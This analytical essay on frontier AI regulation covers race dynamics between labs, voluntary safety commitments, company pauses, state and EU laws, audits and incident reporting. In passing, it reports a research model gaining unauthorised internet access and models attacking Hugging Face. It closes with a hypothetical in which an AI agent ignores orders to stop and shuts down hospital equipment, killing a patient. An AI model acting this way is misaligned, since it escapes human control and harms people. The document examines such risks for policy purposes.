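| Firm rushes | Firm gets 4, rival gets 1 | 2 each |

The firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, rushing gets the firm 4 instead of 3, and if the rival rushes, it gets the firm 2 instead of 1. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both firms understand the problem and sincerely prefer the careful outcome, they can't reach it by acting separately.

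Unlike an exchange of promises, an enforceable rule changes these payoffs. If a regulator takes 2 points from any firm that rushes, rushing against a careful rival yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from being careful. Rushing against a rival that also rushes yields 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 from being careful. Each firm now does better to be careful whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if the regulator catches every offender. Weaker inspection requires a larger penalty. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 4.

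Firms that face each other repeatedly have another way to avoid rushing. Each can stay careful as long as the other does, and rush from then on if the other ever rushes. A firm that breaks this truce gains 1 point immediately, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 1 point in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. With these numbers, the truce can hold if firms value a point in the next round at least half as much as a point today. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles this strategy. The strategy only works if each firm can see what the other is doing and if later rounds matter. A firm that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

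The game leaves out some things that favour restraint. A firm that rushed alone might get less than 3 if its model caused an accident that ruined the firm. Each firm would then prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to be careful too. Amodei's race to the top depends on recruits and customers changing the payoffs in this direction. The game also leaves out other competitors and the public, which could lose far more from a race than any firm could.

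### Promises made together

Companies have tried to escape the dilemma by making the same promises at the same time. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below that point.

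The Seoul promise to stop was unusually clear, but each company set its own threshold and judged its own safeguards, and no one was responsible for penalising a signatory that broke the promise. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic states that it cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the plain wording of what it signed in Seoul.

Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord puts more weight on checking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. It had no dates until early December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan,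 2026) lists them.

| Layer | What each company should do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
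| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Even the December deadlines are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

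The signatories disagree about what they have agreed to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei stressed the accord was only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a finished achievement. According to the text, laws might eventually follow. Outside opinion is divided in much the same way. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomes a path towards self-regulation, though one with open questions (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race will reduce the harm.

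The accord imposes no penalty, so a company that gains by rushing in the game still gains. Its main contribution could be to give the companies a clearer view of what the others are doing, which a truce between repeat players requires. Outside auditors could provide that view if they publish their findings or report them to somebody who can act. None of the accord's four layers includes a duty to stop training or withhold a model. On that point it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, although it is more specific about outside checks. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it, and neither has any Chinese developer.

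The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. King Charles presented them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after talks that began at his Scottish residence in September. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them. The ten principles state, among other things, that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly, and that humans should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

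The Ditchley Foundation, which drafted the text, says it does not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They may help companies and governments discuss values in common terms, but a developer could train almost any model and still claim to have been prudent.

Companies could make a joint promise more exact by agreeing on a numerical limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A lower figure usually means a more capable model, so developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.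 They argue that a company could game the measure, because it could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Pachocki himself points out that the figures are hard to compare across companies and don't reflect improvements that developers make after the first stage of training.

### Do companies keep their promises?

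In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, which the White House obtained in 2023. They turned eight commitments into a detailed marking scheme and applied it to the companies' public record. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

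These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company can have good security and publish nothing about it, partly because details might help thieves. A zero therefore means that the public had no evidence that the company had kept its promise, but it does not prove that the company broke it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached 52%, so companies could fix much of the weakness by adopting what their competitors already do. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development,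 so a company can comply fully with such a framework and still take large risks.

Anthropic also reports on goals it sets for itself. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the results of programmes it ran between April and September. This suggests that a public target with a date can get work done, though Anthropic chose the target and judged the result.

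METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, offers a more demanding check. Anthropic gave it access to internal data, and in November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated this acceleration.

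An outside reviewer found a weakness in a safety report that ordinary readers could hardly have found. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for the data, for much of the argument.

A few days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before it told investors this, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

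Both statements can be true, but the difference between them affects what the policy requires. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold. A finding about future models may not trigger that duty. The trust can still request a review, which is an important safeguard in such cases.

Problems can also start well before anyone reports them publicly, and internal warnings do little good if managers can overrule them without anyone outside the company knowing. Duball cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models attacked Hugging Face.

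### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026 without any law requiring it. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that, as a result, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

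Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up.

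Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. The company loses much less than six weeks of progress because research continues while pretraining is delayed.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law, which may matter more. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from Lifland's group and estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

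Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's offer absurdly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. If six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

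Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the pause on later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be so serious a deception that an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, could settle such questions if they were free to publish what they found.

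These episodes show that a company will accept some delay while its rivals keep working, which the simplest version of the game does not predict. But both companies had their own reasons to pause. OpenAI had lost control of a model's access to the internet, and Anthropic would suffer badly if a thief took its weights. Each could also choose when to resume. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer give up its lead for the sake of safety, and the pauses are weak evidence of whether one would.

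### What company policy does well

Company policy can take effect quickly. In its autumn pause, for example, OpenAI could stop its own training runs and redesign its containment within weeks.

Inside knowledge helps too. Anthropic says its threshold for automated research has been difficult to define. In July 2026 it had to decide whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that it would not, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. One can disagree with that answer, but few people outside a frontier developer would have known enough to raise the question.

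Companies can easily revise their frameworks, and revision does not always weaken them. Anthropic changed its policy four times between April and July 2026. One change gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another required Anthropic to give public notice whenever it redacts part of a Risk Report.

The same freedom allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. A company could let technical staff update tests and definitions quickly, but require the trust's consent and several months' public notice before it weakened a promise about when to stop. Employees, customers and lawmakers would have time to object. Anthropic currently has to publish a change only by the day it takes effect. A longer notice period would make retreat slower and more embarrassing, but the board could repeal these rules unless a contract or statute prevented it.

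## How does a company practice become law?

Legislators who want to regulate frontier models can start from what developers already do, then decide which companies must follow the practice, who will check, and what the penalty for a breach will be. California, New York and Illinois have written the publication of safety frameworks into law, and Illinois has done the same with independent audits. Government testing before release is now common too, but in the United States developers may still legally decline it.

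### Safety frameworks as a legal duty

California's legislators openly borrowed from industry. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, includes a finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks a best practice, but that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, reproducing the enacted text). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same words.

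SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects the weights of unreleased models and manages the risks of using its own models internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

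New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same duty. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice asks developers that sign it to keep a safety framework.

| Law | What it requires | Who oversees it | Largest fine | Whistleblowers |
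|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | Protects staff who work on serious risks |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No section on them |
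| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit, both from January 2028 | State emergency management agency; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Much like California |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Evaluate models and reduce risks; the code adds a framework | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A separate EU directive protects them |

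A developer covered by these state laws can no longer choose to stop publishing its framework. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The whistleblower rules may matter as much as the fines, because employees often know about a breach long before a state official could. In California, a developer may not punish an employee who works on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the public, even if the danger breaks no law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they have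 done about it.

New York and Illinois add a form of registration. To operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement that identifies its main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

None of the three state laws sets a minimum standard for what a framework must promise. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for members before the final votes, states that developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company whose framework promises little therefore has to do little to comply. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause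 in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants Congress to hold every large developer's framework to minimum federal standards. In the EU, a developer has to reduce serious risks whatever its own framework promises.

The American fines are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. A few weeks' lead over a rival is probably worth far more than $1 million. Fines for several violations could add up, though, and a public lawsuit might worry a developer more than the fine.

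### What the laws share, and what fell out of them

The most detailed comparison so far is *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper covers developments up to June 2026 and compares nine documents. Six are state bills: SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, unfinished bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's failed SB 1047. The others are the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic proposed.

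All nine contain four obligations:

1. The developer writes and follows a safety framework.
2. It assesses the risks of its models.
3. It takes measures to reduce those risks.
4. It publishes the framework, though it may redact or summarise it.

Every document except Anthropic's also asks for security measures, such as protection of model weights. All but RAISE and the Seoul commitments protect whistleblowers.

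CSIS calls this an emerging consensus, but it also explains that the nine documents evolved together, with many of the same people and companies involved, so they are not independent judgements. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead one of the groups behind the EU code and co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views on almost every document, while voices from the Global South were absent. The agreement shows what a fairly small circle of lawmakers, researchers and companies could accept, but it is weak evidence that these four obligations are enough.

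The documents differ much more on which models they cover. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations. The state laws begin at 10^26, and their main duties apply only above the revenue limit. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 (two from xAI and one from OpenAI) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true number above 10^26 could be higher, because outsiders can only estimate training compute and the state laws also count compute from later training of the same model. Even so, a developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 would have no duties under these California rules, however capable the models were.

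California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The AI Office can act faster because it can designate a model directly.

The rules also differ in the harms they cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and under EU rules a single death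 can count as a serious incident.

#### The duties that disappeared

SB 1047 would have gone much further than any of the laws that passed. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, including copies and modified versions. It would also have imposed duties on auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were. CSIS reports that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

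Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test for its main duties, so wider coverage cannot explain why he signed it. The large change was in developers' duties. No later state bill in the comparison includes a shutdown duty.

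SB 53 and RAISE also became weaker as they advanced. In the last round of amendments, California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made the risk assessments for internal use confidential. The bill that New York passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The current version has neither that ban nor the original fines, which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

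According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Her stated reason for the changes was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law closely follows California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

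CSIS describes this as a possible "lock-in effect". After California passed a version that industry could accept, New York and legislators in Massachusetts moved towards it. Two members of Congress used the same core duties in a draft federal bill in June 2026. Matching laws are cheaper to follow, but the effect also means that the concessions California's legislators made in the last weeks of one session shaped what other states passed.

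Dropping the ban on risky releases left the largest gap. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS points out that the safety of that outcome depended entirely on the developer's choice. Under any of the three state laws, another company could have published its framework, reported the same test results and released its model anyway, unless its framework ruled that out.

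### The contested step: independent audits

An evaluator tests a model, for example by trying to get it to help make a weapon. An auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures and whether its records support its public statements. Evaluations and audits often appear together in bills and in debate, but a company with a dangerous model could pass an audit if its own framework allowed the model's release.

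In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require audits from 2030, but they removed the requirement in September. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. The legislators said they were carrying out the California Report's advice, but they left out outside evaluation, one of its main proposals.

In New York, opponents attacked the audits early. A coalition letter of May 2025, set out in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, called them a barrier to entry that would hurt new developers most. Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was removed. CSIS says this happened before Hochul signed the bill, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly audit in the version she signed. The replacement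 text of 2026 does not require audits. Supporters are still seeking outside checks through a later bill in the New York State Senate, which would give an outside verifier access to developers' unredacted documents.

Illinois kept its audit requirement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The barrier-to-entry objection is weak here because companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt.

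The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have people with technical experience in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published.

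The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, and Karpf had a similar fear about evaluators inside Anthropic. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law includes random assignment of assessors, which would remove much of this pressure. Illinois also lets a developer restrict the auditor's note-taking and require the work to be done on the developer's premises, and even the attorney general can demand only a redacted copy of the report.

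CSIS raises a different worry, that duties and possible penalties for evaluators could deter the small groups of independent researchers who do this work. The Illinois penalty section names only developers, so this risk seems modest in Illinois. A shortage of qualified auditors is more plausible, and the delay until 2028 gives firms some time to train them.

Europe has not settled who should evaluate models either. The AI Act lets developers evaluate their own. Under the code of practice, developers should use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already judged safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. Industry representatives complained that even this went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

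#### Google's industry-funded regulator

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed another way to organise audits at the federal level, through a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Developers would fund it, and independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. A federal agency would supervise and could overrule it. Its main model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

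Google's plan would work in stages. At first, established audit firms would check each year whether a developer had followed its own framework. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would formally confirm to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied suitable standards for testing and for reducing risks. Meanwhile, FARO would work on common standards and a definition of frontier models based on their capabilities. Later, audits could test whether a model met those standards.

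The last stage would go beyond Illinois, where a framework with weak promises can pass, but Google asks for much less openness. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, and companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report became final. Final reports would go to FARO in confidence, so the public would not learn which companies had failed. Google argues that this protects security findings and trade secrets, which may justify redacting parts of a report but hardly explains keeping the overall verdict secret.

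Supporters point out that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries, which agencies struggle to do, and revise its standards quickly. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, proposed such a body, a FINRA for AI, in April, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation.

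Such quick approval from companies and from an opponent of regulation might mean that the design is sensible, or that those it would regulate expect it to be easy on them. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects to Google's separation of frontier risks, which would get a special regulator, from everyday harms, which Google would leave largely to existing law. This division is a more basic problem than the audits because it lets a company help decide which problems lawmakers treat as serious. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts private assessors only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail. That seems the least a legislature should require, since a body that depends on a few developers for its money and much of its expertise will find it hard to confront all of them at once.

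Companies that signed the White House accord may hire auditors before any of this becomes law.

### Government testing without a statute

Government testing has become routine without legislation. On 5 May 2026 the federal testing body, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that under the new agreements officials can test a model before and after release, sometimes in classified settings, and developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do. When it signed these agreements, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

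Four weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

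The order counts the month's review back from the model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release, as news reports often say. Those partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so officials could see it earlier than the reports suggest. The order gives officials no power to delay the release, and it expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval. If testers found a serious danger on the thirtieth day, they could only warn the developer and ask it to wait.

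The window was a compromise, as earlier plans allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared that the draft would harm the American lead over China. In an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that the NSA director's wide discretion could let a government "weaponize" the process against a company it was fighting. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration at the time.

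Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline. Semafor reported on 4 August that the White House would not say whether it would publish the document, and that the leading developers had not seen the details before a briefing that day. In September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it. The signatories included groups that seldom agree about regulation, such as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards and the procedure. They wrote that if only the largest companies saw the framework, smaller and open-source developers would be at a disadvantage, and those companies could gain influence over their regulator.

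That objection is stronger if the process is less voluntary than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, observes that the order sets up a substantial review system despite its voluntary form. In August ARI went further, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This is an advocacy group's claim, but there is a concrete example of government pressure by another route. CSIS records that on 12 June the administration used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens.

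A developer that depends on the government for contracts, export permission and goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request. The request then works almost like a binding rule, but the developer cannot read the criteria in advance, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rivals alike. A statute would at least have to define the test and specify who may appeal.

### Do companies write their own rules?

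On a hopeful reading of this history, companies try out a practice, and legislators learn from it what is feasible and then require it of everyone. Anthropic took this view in its letter supporting SB 53, which is reproduced in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. It argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that several developers already followed, and that without it, competition might push them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Such a law can be worth having even if it requires nothing new of the best companies, because it holds their rivals to the same practice and makes it harder for any company to back away from it.

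The less hopeful reading is regulatory capture, in which the people who make or enforce the rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Developers wrote the first frameworks and advised the legislators, and their main duty now is to do what their own documents promise. Shutdown duties, release bans and large fines were dropped, as were audits outside Illinois.

Codification could even make frameworks worse. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will prefer promises that are hard to break. "We will pause training if a model passes this test" creates more legal risk than "we will consider appropriate measures".

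Simple regulatory capture does not explain all the facts about SB 53. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Three business associations, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the September version unless legislators amended it. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, no special whistleblower rules for AI and a test based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They got none of these, although they had already won other changes.

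Both readings predict that law and practice will be similar, so the similarity cannot decide between them. Repeating Stelling and colleagues' scoring of safety frameworks once the laws have been in force for a year or two would give better evidence. If the weakest frameworks improve and the strongest hold steady, the laws are spreading good practice. If the strongest become vaguer, the fear about lawyers was justified. Anthropic retreated from its pause promise almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the company gave a different reason, and a single case is weak evidence.

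Records of why legislators dropped particular duties would help too. California may have dropped audits because few people were qualified to do them in 2025, or because developers and their allies objected. By 2028 auditors will have worked under the White House accord and begun work in Illinois, so if California and New York still require no audits then, a shortage of auditors will be a weak explanation.

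A law that leading developers opposed but had to obey would be the strongest evidence against the capture reading. The Illinois audit duty is not a clear example, because OpenAI and Google both support audits of this general kind and Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside check of its procedures. A law that set a minimum standard for frameworks, or created a power to stop a release, would be a much harder test. Until a legislature passes such a law over serious resistance, the capture reading describes the content of these laws better than the hopeful one, even though advocacy groups did much of the work to get them passed.

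Enforcement could change that judgement sooner. If an attorney general sued over a vague promise and persuaded a court to read it strictly, the existing laws would have more force than their wording suggests. The frameworks will remain close to the voluntary promises they replaced if no state ever sues, or if auditors find serious breaches and no one acts.

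## What happens when several governments regulate the same model?

Suppose a developer sells one frontier model in New York, California and the European Union. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, earned over $500 million last year and signed the EU's code of practice. At nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff learn that a patient died in a Lyon hospital after an AI agent running on the model shut down some equipment. The agent had been repairing the hospital's computers and had ignored orders to stop. The hospital has since restored its systems.

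New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and California's SB 53 (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The definition includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, so the Lyon death very probably counts. Neither law limits the duty to report to incidents that cause harm inside the state. RAISE applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

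Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Future of Life Institute's copy). The code of practice sets the deadline in days (*Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). A developer that had not signed the code would have no fixed deadline and might dispute which delays are "undue".

| | New York | California | European Union |
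|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| Deadline | 72 hours: Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | 15 days: Tuesday 16 March | 10 days for a death: Thursday 11 March |
| First report | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | The same | Dates, victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response, advice to the authorities |
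| Later reports | Optional corrections | Optional corrections | Update every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Largest fine for not reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines can also be shorter. If the agent were still running in other hospitals and might soon cause another death, both state laws would give the developer 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, presumably a French one. If the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU code would allow two days.

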